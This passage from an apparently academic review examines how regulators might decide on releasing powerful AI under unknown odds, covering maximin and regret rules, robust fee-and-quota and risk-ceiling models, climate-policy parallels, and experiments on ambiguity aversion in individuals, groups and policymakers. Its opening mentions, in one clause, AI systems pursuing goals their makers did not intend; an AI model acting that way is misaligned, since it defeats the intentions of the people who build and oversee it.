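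Tokson defends the risk estimates by arguing that each step towards extinction has some precedent. Machines already beat humans in narrow fields, AI systems have pursued goals that their makers did not intend, and invasive species have wiped out native ones. Forecasters can therefore estimate the probability of each step and multiply the results. This helps show that the threat is realistic, as Gardiner requires, but it weakens the first condition, because better estimates leave less reason to ignore them and look only at the worst outcome. Tokson also relies on the claim that a majority of surveyed AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. According to Roussel and colleagues, 38% to 51.4% of more than 2,700 researchers gave such a figure, so "a majority" is true only at the top of that range.

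The second condition is the hardest to meet. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers the objection that maximin is trivial, since people should obviously remove a danger of catastrophe if they can do so while giving up almost nothing. But real precautions are expensive, and removing the worst dangers of AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety. A government that cares about those gains does not meet Rawls's condition. Tokson accepts that regulation would be a mistake if it were likely to prevent more benefit than harm.

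The second objection is that only infinitely risk-averse people would choose based solely on the worst outcome. Someone offered a 99.9999% chance of great wealth would be foolish to refuse because of the remaining 0.0001%. Sunstein replies that the odds are known in this example, unlike in the cases at issue. He concedes that the objection has force when the range of possible probabilities is narrow and low. If officials know that the chance of disaster is between 0.02% and 0.05%, they should not act as though disaster were certain.

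Others deny that unknown probabilities exist, because Savage's theory implies that every choice reveals an implicit probability. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors' choices also reveal probabilities, and nobody would base policy on those. This is a good objection to treating an implicit probability as knowledge, but it does not refute the Bayesian point that regulators still have to act as if the risk were above or below some threshold.

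Sunstein thinks the fourth objection is the strongest, that complete ignorance of the odds is rare and regulators can usually give at least a range. With a range, they may be able to use break-even analysis. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth adopting even if the benefits are at the low end. Similarly, if a technology's costs are $500 million and its benefits are at least $600 million, a ban would be a mistake.

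Break-even analysis does not settle the regulator's original choice, because the break-even probability is 10% and forecasts of catastrophe run from 1% to 20%. For such cases, Sunstein suggests comparing how good or bad the outcomes are without using probabilities. Maximin is attractive if one option's worst outcome is far worse than the other's and little is lost by being cautious. If two options have similar worst outcomes and one has a much better best outcome, he would choose that one. He also warns that a society facing many possible catastrophes of unknown probability could spend so much on eliminating even one of them that it had nothing left for lesser but still severe hazards, including some with a 90% chance of occurring.

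In the case of the careless rival, the value of −100 could represent a 40% chance of catastrophe if the rival releases its system, since 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 400 = −100. The worst outcome is then −400 whether the regulator releases or delays, so maximin no longer favours either. The precautionary argument therefore requires showing that delay avoids a catastrophe, not only that release might cause one.

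Strong precautions can also be reasonable without ambiguity aversion. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) model a planner with ordinary risk aversion and definite probabilities who would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. The planner might prefer to give up transformative AI altogether if the risk could not be eliminated. A government may therefore restrict AI heavily just because it values survival highly.

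### Limits that hold whatever developers learn

Regulators also do not know what AI companies will discover. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) looked for the policy with the best guaranteed result. In their model, a regulator and a developer start with the same belief about whether a technology is beneficial or harmful. The developer privately learns more as development proceeds and always wants to go at least as far as the regulator would with the same belief. The regulator sets a schedule of taxes without knowing how much or how fast the developer will learn.

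The best policy is a fixed fee for taking part, no further tax on development up to a quota, and a ban on exceeding it. Suppose the starting belief is that the technology is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful. If it is beneficial, development to level *l* is worth *l* to the regulator and *l* to the developer. If it is harmful, the regulator loses 0.15*l*² and the developer only 0.05*l*², because others bear most of the damage. On the starting belief, the regulator would stop at about 3.3 and the developer at 10. The quota maximizes their combined expected payoff, *l* − 0.1*l*², so it is 5. The fee takes all of the developer's expected gain at that level, 1.875. Adding the regulator's own expected payoff of 0.625 gives a guarantee of 2.5.

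The proof has three steps:

1. The developer might learn nothing. In that case no schedule can give the regulator more than the largest combined payoff, which is 2.5, so no policy can guarantee more.
2. Under the fee and quota, a developer who learns nothing stops at 5, and the regulator gets exactly 2.5.
3. Learning can only help the regulator. The developer will still pay the fee, because it could always ignore what it learns. If it stops early after bad news, the regulator, who is more cautious, is glad that it stopped. If it carries on to 5, the regulator is no worse off on average than before.

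A tax that rose with each step of development might make the developer stop when the regulator would prefer it to continue. Without a quota, the danger is what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, in which each month without a disaster makes the developer slightly more confident, enough to continue but not enough for the regulator to agree. In the example, a developer who learned nothing and faced no quota would go to 10, and the regulator would lose 2.5 before counting the fee.

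The policy resembles the "regulatory sandboxes" in which companies may test new products freely within set limits. It does not have to be permanent. If the regulator learns too, the quota should rise or fall with the regulator's own beliefs, not the developer's assurances.

The policy is robust to ignorance about learning, but the quota still depends heavily on a single starting belief about harm. In the example, raising the initial probability that the technology is beneficial from 50% to 80% raises the quota from 5 to 20. Experts' estimates of this probability for AI differ by much more than that. The model also has only one developer, so it leaves out the risk that a rival overtakes a developer that stops at the quota.

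Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, accounts for the threat of a rival by asking whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe and that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late. The unknown is how much safety research reduces the risk. The scenario follows estimates by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2027 dates, in which 18 months of development at full speed carry a 75% chance of catastrophe.

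Without any safety research, the final system's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, so research must halve the risk nearly six times. At the assumed productivity, this takes about 17 months even if a company uses all its computing power. The regulator has 30 months, made up of 18 months of normal development and the permitted 12-month delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can stay within both the risk ceiling and the permitted delay.

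Gan's main policy is to spend the first year entirely on safety research and then follow the normal path of development. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the company then needs only an eighth of it for development, instead of half, and can put the rest into safety. The company keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years.

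In this model, a worst-case planner pauses early, because knowledge gained early protects every later system, and then develops AI as fast as before. But the guarantee depends on the minimum productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. A regulator who cannot rule out that safety research achieves almost nothing cannot make that guarantee.

### Why climate policy has a clearer answer

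Economists have applied the same ideas to climate change for longer, and in that work ambiguity aversion usually favours faster action. In 2013, Antony Millner, Simon Dietz and Geoffrey Heal applied the smooth model to climate policy and found that cutting emissions becomes more valuable as ambiguity aversion rises. In 2017, Loïc Berger, Johannes Emmerling and Massimo Tavoni also found that ambiguity aversion justifies larger cuts. In their model, this was mainly because of how disagreement between experts changes as emissions fall, since cuts are attractive if they bring the forecasts closer together.

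*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule, minimax regret. A policy's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best policy for that future, and the rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The paper compares 100 policies across 100 versions of the climate and the economy. The chosen policy ends net emissions by 2050, nearly thirty years earlier than the policy chosen by weighting every version equally. The rule leads to faster cuts because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes, on average, around four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little, and the largest regret is about fifteen times as great.

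Without a rival, the AI regulator's largest regret from release is 50, if the chance of catastrophe turns out to be 20%, and its largest regret from delay is 45, if the chance turns out to be 1%. A regulator that minimizes its largest regret therefore delays, by a small margin. With a rival that release would stop, the largest regret from delay rises to 45 + 150*q*, which passes 50 once *q* could exceed about 3%. That is a tenth of the threshold under the maxmin rule, so the regret rule, which speeds up climate policy, would have this regulator release the AI system on a much weaker suspicion of the rival. The rule has different effects because cutting emissions too fast wastes money, while delaying AI can let a careless rival cause the catastrophe first.

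## Experiments on individuals: how common ambiguity aversion is and when it reverses

In the smooth model, a regulator with *a* = 0.005 releases the AI system and one with *a* = 0.01 delays it, but no theorem establishes which value is realistic. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on how people respond to unknown odds, and the responses vary more than most of the models assume.

### Measuring the premium

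A choice between Ellsberg's two urns shows which one a person prefers but not by how much. To measure the strength of the preference, experimenters find the person's matching probability, the known chance of winning that they consider as good as the unknown one. It is 40% for the person who gave up ten percentage points to avoid urn B.

Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity aversion is the exception*, describe a typical procedure. Participants picked a colour before they knew what it was for. They would win €20 if a chip of that colour was drawn from a bag of 100 chips in two colours, whose mix even the experimenters did not know. They compared this bet with nine others, with known chances of winning €20 that rose from 25% to 65% in steps of five points. If someone preferred the unknown bag to a 40% chance but not to a 45% chance, the experimenters recorded 42.5%. Risk aversion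 cancels out, as it does with Ellsberg's urns.

The procedure needs a neutral benchmark, which is 50% here because participants have no reason to think their own colour is the rarer one. Events outside the laboratory have no such symmetry. If someone values a bet on a serious AI accident next year the same as a bet with a known 10% chance of winning, they may dislike ambiguity, or they may think an accident is unlikely.

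Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events*, found a way round this problem. They divide the possible outcomes into three events and ask for a matching probability for each event and each pair of events. Suppose the question is how many serious AI accidents a regulator will record next year, and someone gives these answers:

| Single event | Matching probability | Pair of events | Matching probability |
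|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 30% | 30 or fewer | 50% |
| 10 to 30 | 25% | 10 or more | 40% |
| More than 30 | 20% | Fewer than 10, or more than 30 | 45% |
| Average | 25% | Average | 45% |

Whatever this person expects, their probabilities for the three single events must add up to 1, and those for the three pairs must add up to 2. If the person were neutral towards ambiguity, the averages would therefore be one third and two thirds. The aversion index is 1 minus both averages, here 1 − 0.25 − 0.45 = 0.30, and is zero for a neutral person. The index is twice the average premium, which is 15 percentage points here.

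A second index measures insensitivity, the tendency to treat all uncertain events as roughly fifty-fifty. It is 0 for someone who responds fully to the difference between pairs and single events, valuing the pairs 33 points higher on average, and 1 for someone who values them alike. Here the pairs average only 20 points more, so the index is 1 − 3 × 0.20 = 0.40.

Baillon and colleagues tested the method on 104 students in Rotterdam, who bet on how far the Amsterdam stock index would move during the experiment. Students without a time limit had an aversion index of about −0.07, so if anything they liked the ambiguity slightly. Their insensitivity index, which measures how poorly people distinguish between more and less likely events, was 0.15. A limit of 25 seconds per choice raised insensitivity to 0.34 but left aversion unchanged.

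### How many people are averse

Oechssler and Roomets (2014), in *A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity*, collected 40 studies of Ellsberg's urns. The share of ambiguity-averse participants ranged from 8% to 93%, with an average of 56.6%. Some of these people may have been indifferent and chosen the known odds to break a tie. In the studies that checked for a strict preference, the average was 51.2%.

Oechssler and Roomets also tested whether ambiguity aversion came from suspicion of the experimenters. Students hammered nails into a board without knowing why. The board then became the back of a box in which rubber balls would bounce off the nails into black and white bins. The count in each bin would set the numbers of blue and yellow marbles in an urn of 30, so nobody could have rigged the mix. The other 9 or 11 marbles were green. Each student made a single bet, and about 40% were averse, much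 the same as in a version where someone could have manipulated the mix. Suspicion of the experimenters therefore explains little of the aversion in this experiment.

Most other studies ask for several decisions and pay out on one of them at random, which can hide aversion. *Randomize at your own Risk* points out that someone who bets on an ambiguous event in one question and against it in another is hedged in the same way as someone who tosses a coin to choose a colour for urn B. This payment method may have lowered some of the 40 figures, but Oechssler and Roomets, who avoided it, found less aversion than the average study.

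Surveys of the general population give similar results. In January 2010, 1,933 members of the LISS panel, a representative Dutch panel, completed *Ambiguity Aversion and Household Portfolio Choice*, a questionnaire that offered bets with known and unknown odds. Oechssler and Roomets list 68% of this Dutch sample as ambiguity averse, compared with 51% in a survey of American households. Olivier L'Haridon, Ferdinand Vieider and colleagues tested almost 3,000 students in 30 countries and reported in 2018 that people were ambiguity averse for gains in every country, but much less so for losses. A few economic characteristics explained much of the difference between countries, but most of the variation between individuals was unexplained.

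von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2025), in *The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes*, followed 2,177 Dutch adults through six rounds of bets on the stock market between 2018 and 2021. The average premium was only 3.4 points. The middle half of the estimates ran from a liking for ambiguity worth about 6 points to a dislike worth 13. The sample split into four groups, each with 20–30% of the people. One was nearly neutral, one averse and one mildly ambiguity-seeking, and the choices of the fourth were too erratic to reveal much.

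Differences of this size are enough to change the decision in the AI example. Suppose winning a bet on urn B is worth 100 units of utility and every mix of balls is equally likely. In the smooth model, someone with *a* = 0.005 has a premium of about 2 points, and someone with *a* = 0.01 has a premium of about 4. The regulator switches from release to delay at about 3 points, which is close to the Dutch average. If people are proportionally as cautious about a powerful AI system as they are about €20, roughly half the population would release the system and half would delay it, even if everyone accepted the same forecasts and payoffs.

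### When the preference reverses

Ellsberg's bets offer a moderate chance of a gain, but people's attitudes to unknown odds can differ for other bets. *Ambiguity attitudes* (Trautmann and van de Kuilen, 2015), a survey of the experiments, found that people tend to avoid unknown odds for likely gains and unlikely losses, but to seek them for unlikely gains and likely losses.

Kocher and colleagues tested this pattern on 289 participants, each of whom faced only one type of bet. Bets on unlikely events used a bag with ten possible colours, so the benchmark was 10%. In the loss versions, participants started with €20 and could lose it.

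| Bet | Expected attitude | Chose the unknown bag | Chose it, leaving out people close to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning €20 | Averse | 39% | 15% |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | Seeking | 48% | 65% |
| 10% chance of winning €20 | Seeking | 58% | 71% |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | Averse | 63% | 28% |

In each type of bet, between 63% and 78% of participants had matching probabilities close to neutral. Many people who choose the known urn in Ellsberg's test therefore have only a slight preference for it. The remaining participants fit the expected pattern in all four rows, but each row had only 17 to 26 of them. In the whole sample, most people facing an unlikely loss chose the unknown bag, the opposite of the survey's prediction. The evidence for aversion is weakest for unlikely losses, which matter most for AI catastrophe.

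The models can explain the reversal. Suppose someone has a best guess at each probability but only partly trusts it, so their set of priors mixes the guess with every other possibility. If they give the guess a weight of 40%, an event they think is 10% likely could have any probability from 4% to 64%. The range extends much further above the guess than below it, which makes a gain more attractive and a loss more frightening. For a likely event, the range extends mostly downwards, which has the opposite effect.

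In this model, the insensitivity index is the weight a person withholds from their guess, and its median in the Dutch sample was about 0.6. The median aversion corresponds to an α of about 0.55 in the alpha-maxmin rule, so people weigh the worst case only slightly more than the best. The table applies these two figures to four possible effects of AI, using illustrative guesses of 10% and 70%.

| Effect of AI | Best guess | Range of priors | Treated like a known chance of | Attitude |
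|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance for everyone | 10% | 4–64% | 31% | Seeking |
| Better everyday services | 70% | 28–88% | 55% | Averse |
| Catastrophe | 10% | 4–64% | 37% | Averse |
| Loss of one's own job | 70% | 28–88% | 61% | Seeking |

The same person can therefore be excited about abundance and afraid of catastrophe, and act as if both were much likelier than they believe. They may also prepare too little for losing their job. Someone who expects AI to replace them might spend less on retraining than they would if official statistics confirmed the 70% chance, because not knowing the odds lets them hope the risk is lower.

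Little of this fear of catastrophe is due to ambiguity aversion. If α were 0.5, meaning no overall dislike of ambiguity, the person would still treat the catastrophe like a known 34% risk. Insensitivity accounts for 24 of the 27 points by which the risk they act on exceeds their best guess. An observer who sees only how someone responds to AI catastrophe cannot tell insensitivity from aversion. A better test is whether the person is also too eager to bet on unlikely benefits. Insensitivity makes people give more weight to both unlikely benefits and unlikely harms, while aversion makes them give more weight to the harms and less to the benefits.

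The attitudes in the table are more reliable than the percentages, which come from small bets on share prices. The model also assumes that people are as averse to ambiguity for losses as for gains. Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2021) note in *Belief hedges* that, for losses overall, ambiguity seeking is more common than ambiguity aversion. Accounting for this would lower the figures for catastrophe and job loss.

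The calculation fails completely for very small probabilities. It would turn the expert panel's 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 into a known probability of 33%. *Belief hedges* recommends using the indexes only for events with a probability between 5% and 95%, which excludes many forecasts of catastrophe. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu (2018), in *Zooming in on ambiguity attitudes*, measured attitudes to very unlikely events directly and found that people overweighted them. People also gave an unlikely event more weight on its own than as part of a larger event. They may therefore give extinction by AI more weight when they consider it separately than when they consider all causes of extinction together.

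A decision to release an AI system usually combines a probable gain with an improbable loss. In another of Kocher and colleagues' bets, participants had a 10% chance of losing €10 and otherwise won €10. When asked to choose directly, 58% of the 69 participants chose the unknown bag, but their matching probabilities showed mild ambiguity aversion. Because the result changed with the form of the question, it is hard to say whether ambiguity makes people more or less willing to take such a gamble.

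### Why people avoid unknown odds

One explanation is that people dislike betting on subjects they feel ignorant about. In 1991, the psychologists Chip Heath and Amos Tversky asked people factual questions and how confident they were in each answer. Participants could then bet on their answer or on a lottery with a chance of winning equal to their stated confidence. People who felt knowledgeable tended to bet on their answers, even though the odds were vaguer than the lottery's, while people who were mostly guessing preferred the lottery. People who knew a lot about politics but little about football preferred political bets to games of chance, and games of chance to football bets. Engineers who feel competent to judge AI may therefore be willing to accept its unknown odds while other people avoid them, even if they all agree on the probability of a bad outcome.

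Comparison can also make people feel ignorant. In 1995, Craig Fox and Tversky asked students how much they would pay for a chance to win $100 by guessing the colour of a chip drawn from a bag with a known or unknown mix of colours. Students who priced both bags offered about $24 for the known mix and $15 for the unknown one. When separate groups each priced one bag, both offered about $18. Clare Chow and Rakesh Sarin later found that the gap shrinks without a comparison but does not disappear. An AI system may therefore seem less attractive beside a familiar technology with a long safety record than it does alone.

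Other people may avoid ambiguity because they find it hard to combine probabilities, as Yoram Halevy's 2007 experiment with two-stage lotteries suggested. In 2015, Mohammed Abdellaoui, Peter Klibanoff and Laetitia Placido found a substantially weaker link between the two. This difficulty therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and teaching people to combine forecasts would probably remove only part of their caution.

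Golman, Gurney and Loewenstein (2020), in *Information Gaps for Risk and Ambiguity*, argue that people avoid ambiguity because thinking about unanswered questions is uncomfortable. This could explain why comparison matters, since a bag with a known mix draws attention to what people don't know about the other. It also implies that people could become more averse to AI's unknown odds because the news makes them think about those odds more often, even if experts have learned nothing new.

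The source of the ambiguity matters too. In 1999, Michael Smithson found that most people prefer sources who agree on a vague answer to sources who give precise but contradictory answers. In *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs* (2012), Aurélien Baillon, Laure Cabantous and Peter Wakker confirmed that people treat conflicting and imprecise forecasts differently when some of the advisers are certain, even if the information is equivalent. People also gave extra weight to advisers who expressed certainty. Forecasters who are sure that AI will destroy humanity, or sure that it will not, may therefore influence people more than their numbers justify, an effect that an average of all the forecasts would hide.

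### From urns to other decisions

Experiments with Ellsberg's urns seem to exaggerate how far people depart from ambiguity neutrality. Li, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *The Rich Domain of Ambiguity Explored*, found that attitudes were closer to neutral for natural events than for urns. Attitudes did not depend on the kind of outcome at stake, but they did depend on the source of the uncertainty, so results for one kind of event may not apply to another.

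People still show strong insensitivity when they bet on natural events. One of the Dutch stock market bets paid if an investment in the index gained more than 10% in six months. This had happened in 24% of past half-years, and participants on average thought it had happened in 31%, but they valued the bet like a known 36% chance. They valued the opposite bet like a known 52% chance, far below its past frequency of 76%. The two matching probabilities add up to 88% rather than 100%, so on average participants were also somewhat ambiguity averse.

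These measurements are very noisy. In 14% of the comparisons where one event included another, participants gave the smaller event a higher matching probability, which no theory of ambiguity allows. Individuals' aversion in the first three rounds had a correlation of only 0.25 with their aversion in the last three. After von Gaudecker and colleagues corrected for measurement error, though, the relationship was close to one-to-one, so people seem to have stable attitudes that a single test measures badly. Aversion and insensitivity were both unusually high in May 2020, soon after the pandemic disrupted the markets, but the increase did not last.

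Insensitivity to ambiguity is more clearly linked to behaviour than aversion is. *Ambiguity Attitudes in a Large Representative Sample* (Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker, 2016) found that the more insensitive people in the 2010 Dutch survey were less likely to own shares or a private business. Its abstract describes the relationship between aversion and share ownership as weak. In the later Dutch study, risky investments were most common in the nearly neutral group and least common in the averse group, even after allowing for wealth and risk aversion. Trautmann and van de Kuilen found mixed results in earlier research on behaviour outside the laboratory.

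The November 2019 round of the Dutch study added bets on whether the coming winter would be unusually warm or cold. After correcting for measurement error, von Gaudecker and colleagues found that people who were averse to ambiguity about shares were similarly averse to ambiguity about the climate. Insensitivity carried over less well and was higher for the climate. If AI follows the same pattern, researchers could use people's financial bets to predict fairly well how much they dislike unknown odds about AI, but would have to ask about AI itself to learn how uncertain those odds seem to them.

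## Experiments on groups and policymakers

These experiments tested students and Dutch adults, but ministers, regulators, directors and diplomats will decide whether a company may release a powerful AI system, usually after talking to colleagues and on behalf of others. Few experiments have tested such people. The most relevant, Berger and Bosetti's *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?* (2020), tested 80 people from 49 countries at the Paris climate conference in December 2015. Forty-three were negotiators, including three heads of delegation, and most of the others represented campaign groups or did research.

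### Two experts who contradict each other

In interviews of about 15 minutes, participants considered four urns of red and black balls:

- The known urn held 50 red balls and 50 black ones.
- The coin urn held either 100 red balls or 100 black ones, depending on the toss of a fair coin.
- The experts' urn held an unknown number of balls. One expert said that all of them were red, and the other said that all of them were black.
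- The unknown urn held 100 balls in an unknown mix, like Ellsberg's urn B.

Participants compared the known urn with each of the other three. They picked a colour for each urn and then chose which urn to bet on, or said they were indifferent. A correct bet paid €50. The instructions described both experts as experienced, with excellent track records, so participants had no obvious reason to trust one more than the other.

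The experts' urn resembles AI forecasting because a minister who asked Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun about the chance of doom from AI would also hear two prominent specialists contradict each other.

Berger and Bosetti repeated the experiment with 189 students in Italy, for a prize of €15.

| Urn compared with the known urn | Policymakers: disliked it | Indifferent | Preferred it | Students: disliked it | Indifferent | Preferred it |
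|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin urn | 30.0% | 51.2% | 18.8% | 17.5% | 70.9% | 11.6% |
| Experts' urn | 51.2% | 28.8% | 20.0% | 62.4% | 31.2% | 6.3% |
| Unknown urn | 57.5% | 27.5% | 15.0% | 70.4% | 20.6% | 9.0% |

By Ellsberg's test, 57.5% of the policymakers were ambiguity averse, a smaller share than among the students. Because the sample was 80 people, the true share could easily lie between 47% and 68%, even if the volunteers were typical of people at such conferences.

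In both samples, about a quarter of the people who avoided the unknown urn did not avoid the experts' urn. This is odd under the smooth model, because the experts' urn is the more ambiguous of the two for someone who trusts both experts equally. The chance of winning is either 0 or 100%. Someone with *a* = 0.005 and a prize worth 100 units would give up about 6 percentage points of their chance of winning to avoid it, but only 2 to avoid the unknown urn. Some participants may have believed one expert more than the other. Since they could choose their own colour, they would then have thought their chance of winning was better than even. Contradictory experts may therefore make some officials more cautious about AI, while others believe one expert and feel more confident.

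### Is it a mistake in arithmetic?

The coin urn tests Yoram Halevy's suggestion that people avoid ambiguity because they cannot combine probabilities. It requires almost no calculation, since a bet on either colour wins if the coin falls the right way. Of the ambiguity-averse participants, 22 of the 46 policymakers and 93 of the 133 students were indifferent between the coin urn and the known urn. These participants disliked unknown odds even though they could combine known ones.

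Policymakers' attitudes to the experts' urn also predicted their attitudes to the unknown urn much better than their attitudes to the coin urn did. Of the policymakers from OECD countries, a group of mostly rich democracies, 74% valued the coin urn correctly, compared with 28% of the others, but the two groups were about equally likely to be neutral towards ambiguity. Berger and Bosetti conclude that ambiguity aversion comes from how people regard unknown probabilities and need not involve a failure to calculate the odds.

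The evidence is weaker for the negotiators. Only 15 of the 43 negotiators treated the coin urn like the known one. Of the 30 who were not neutral towards ambiguity, 7 did so, compared with 17 of 28 among the other participants. Most of the support for the conclusion therefore comes from students and from delegates who do not negotiate. Many negotiators may dislike two-stage gambles.

The bets were also very different from the decisions participants make at work. Only one respondent in 50 played for real money, so each participant's expected winnings were about 50 cents. Nobody could lose anything, while individuals seem least consistently averse to ambiguity when they face unlikely losses. Participants bet for themselves and were not accountable to anyone, and the study recorded which urn they preferred but not how much they would give up for it. It shows that many policymakers are averse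 to ambiguity, but not that this affects how they negotiate.

A companion study at the same conference gave policymakers a task closer to their work. In *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues (2017) asked them how much the world would warm by 2100, showed them a summary of climate models' forecasts and asked again. Policymakers gave the forecasts less weight than their own earlier beliefs. European MBA students started from similar beliefs but moved closer to the forecasts. Showing the individual models' estimates alongside the overall range made policymakers somewhat more responsive. If the same is true of AI, a new survey of experts may change officials' minds very little, and publishing each expert's figure alongside the range may influence them more than publishing the range alone.

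### Talking it over

Officials rarely decide alone, and discussion could change their attitude to ambiguity. Keller, Sarin and Sounderpandian (*An examination of ambiguity aversion*, 2007) expected discussion to reduce ambiguity aversion, because two people might reason better than one and would share any blame. They asked 70 business students how much they would pay for tickets that could win $100. The students then formed 35 random pairs, and each pair agreed on a price to split equally for a ticket that would pay each member $100 if it won.

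| Ticket | Individuals | Pairs, per person |
|---|---|---|
| Bag with 50 red and 50 white balls | $23.94 | $20.27 |
| Bag with an unknown mix | $11.21 | $10.79 |
| Ambiguity premium | $12.73 | $9.48 |

The premium fell a little but remained large. Two other comparisons, between familiar and unfamiliar distances and between familiar and unfamiliar sports, produced almost the same gap for pairs as for individuals. Across all the tickets, pairs offered less than the average of their members' earlier prices in 125 cases and more in only 52. Pairs lowered their price for the bag with known odds more often than for the ambiguous bag, so their caution was not specific to ambiguity. Keller and colleagues suggest that the member with the lower price had more influence. But the payments were hypothetical, so members had little reason to argue.

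In *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2013) had 272 students bet on the colour of a slip drawn from an envelope of 36. The students knew how many slips were red, which varied from 9 to 14 between envelopes, but not how many of the rest were blue or green. An ambiguity-neutral student bets on blue or green if there are fewer than 12 red slips, and on red if there are more. An ambiguity-averse student also bets on red at 11 or fewer. Only 8.1% of the students were averse, while 60.2% were neutral, 11.8% liked ambiguity and the rest followed no consistent pattern.

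The students then discussed the problem in pairs, and each bet again. Nearly every pair had at least one neutral member. In some sessions, both members received an extra $1.25 if they won after making identical choices for all six envelopes. The bonus was too small to make anyone agree without being convinced, but it raised the share of pairs who agreed from 30.5% to 84%. After discussion, 68.7% of students were neutral in the sessions with a bonus and 65.2% in those without.

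These gains came from students who had liked ambiguity or chosen inconsistently. Of the people in mixed pairs, 22 went from liking ambiguity to neutrality and only 9 went the other way. Changes between aversion and neutrality nearly balanced, with 9 people becoming neutral and 10 becoming averse. Charness and colleagues found that discussion did not reduce aversion, although few of their students were averse to begin with.

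An ambiguity-neutral partner can point out that tossing a coin to choose between blue and green hedges the bet. If 10 of an envelope's 36 slips are red and the rest are blue or green, the toss wins with probability 13/36, against 10/36 for red. An AI regulator usually cannot hedge this way, because nobody normally offers regulators a contract that pays out after a catastrophe. Urn experiments may therefore exaggerate how far discussion can make people ambiguity-neutral about AI.

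Keck, Diecidue and Budescu (2014), in *Group decisions under ambiguity*, found a broader effect. Participants decided alone, alone after talking to two others, or jointly in groups of three. Groups and individuals who had talked to others were more often neutral towards ambiguity than individuals who had not. Both aversion to ambiguity and liking for it became less common, perhaps because neutrality is the easiest position to defend in an argument. According to Charness and colleagues, the neutral share in an early draft was 28–34% for individuals deciding alone and 25–35% after interaction, depending on the gamble. The shift was statistically significant but can't have been large.

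### Voting without discussion

*Are individuals more risk and ambiguity averse in a group environment or alone?* (Brunette, Cabantous and Couture, 2015) reports an experiment with 60 students, who made decisions alone and in groups of three. To isolate the effect of voting, the experiment let group members see each other's choices but not talk. The students chose ten times between an urn with five black and five white balls and an urn with an unknown mix. The prize for the unknown urn was always €9, while the prize for the known one fell from €13 to €2, so choosing the known urn more often indicated greater ambiguity aversion. Half the students voted by majority, and the other half had up to five rounds to reach a unanimous decision.

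The paper's abstract reports that people tend to be more ambiguity averse in groups. Some later work repeats this, while other work reports no significant change. The changes in the data went in both directions, and none is statistically significant. The share of averse students rose from 43.3% to 46.6%, a difference of two students, but the average number of times students chose the known urn fell from 6.10 to 5.63 under majority voting and from 5.37 to 5.20 under unanimity.

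Both can happen at once because strong aversion gave way to mild aversion. When deciding alone, 30% of students chose the known urn seven or more times, compared with 12% in groups. The share who chose it exactly six times, once more than a neutral person would, rose from 13% to 35%. Brunette and colleagues read one of their regressions as a sign of greater aversion in groups. According to its coefficients, being in a group made students less likely to pick the known urn when its prize was below about €8.60 and more likely above that. Since a neutral person switches at €9, this looks more like a move towards neutrality.

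### Answering for other people

Everyone had a say in these votes, but *Collective choices under ambiguity* (Levati, Napel and Soraperra, 2017) examines what happens when some people do not. In the experiment, 447 students in Jena could bet €20 on an urn with a 45% chance of winning, or on black or white being drawn from an urn with an unknown mix of the two. Whatever mix a person expects, one of the colours has at least an even chance, so anyone who prefers the 45% bet to a bet on either colour is ambiguity averse.

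Every student made these choices both alone and in a group of three, without discussion. Some groups followed the majority. In others, the computer picked one or two members at random after everyone had chosen, and their choices decided the bet for all three. When deciding alone, 43% of the students were ambiguity averse.

| How the group decides | Averse under this rule | Averse in the group but not alone | Averse alone but not in the group |
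|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 46% | 13 students | 13 students |
| Two random delegates | 56% | 30 students | 5 students |
| One random delegate | 52% | 21 students | 12 students |

Majority voting made no difference on balance, but students became more ambiguity-averse when they might have to decide for somebody without a say. This effect did not grow with responsibility, although one would expect it to. It was clear with two delegates but weaker with a single delegate, who made the whole decision, and there it was significant in only some of the tests. Levati and colleagues suggest that a single member without a vote is enough to make people fear blame. Between 70% and 82% of the students chose consistently alone and in the group, so the rule did not matter for most of them.

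Earlier experiments, which Levati and colleagues review, also suggest that people avoid ambiguity because they fear blame. In 1986, Shawn Curley, Frank Yates and Richard Abrams found that people avoided ambiguity more when a group of peers was watching. In 2009, A. V. Muthukrishnan, Luc Wathieu and Alison Jing Xu reported that people were more averse to ambiguity when the true odds would later be revealed in front of others rather than in private. In 2008, Stefan Trautmann, Ferdinand Vieider and Peter Wakker found much less aversion when nobody else could judge the choice. People who lose a bet with unknown odds may look foolish, because they can't put the loss down to bad luck as easily as they could if the odds were known.

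Responsibility does not seem to make people more cautious about everything. In experiments with known odds, people deciding for others sometimes took more risk than people deciding for themselves, sometimes less and sometimes the same amount. Two studies found that responsibility made people less sensitive to losses.

The most likely explanation for these results is that discussion makes people more ambiguity-neutral, while responsibility and the fear of blame make them more cautious. Keller's pairs don't fit this well, because they stayed ambiguity-averse after talking. Lack of money is only a partial explanation, because Keck's participants had no bonus for agreeing either. None of the five studies made people debate a choice and then defend it to outsiders, as politicians do.

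### Boards, regulators, cabinets and treaty conferences

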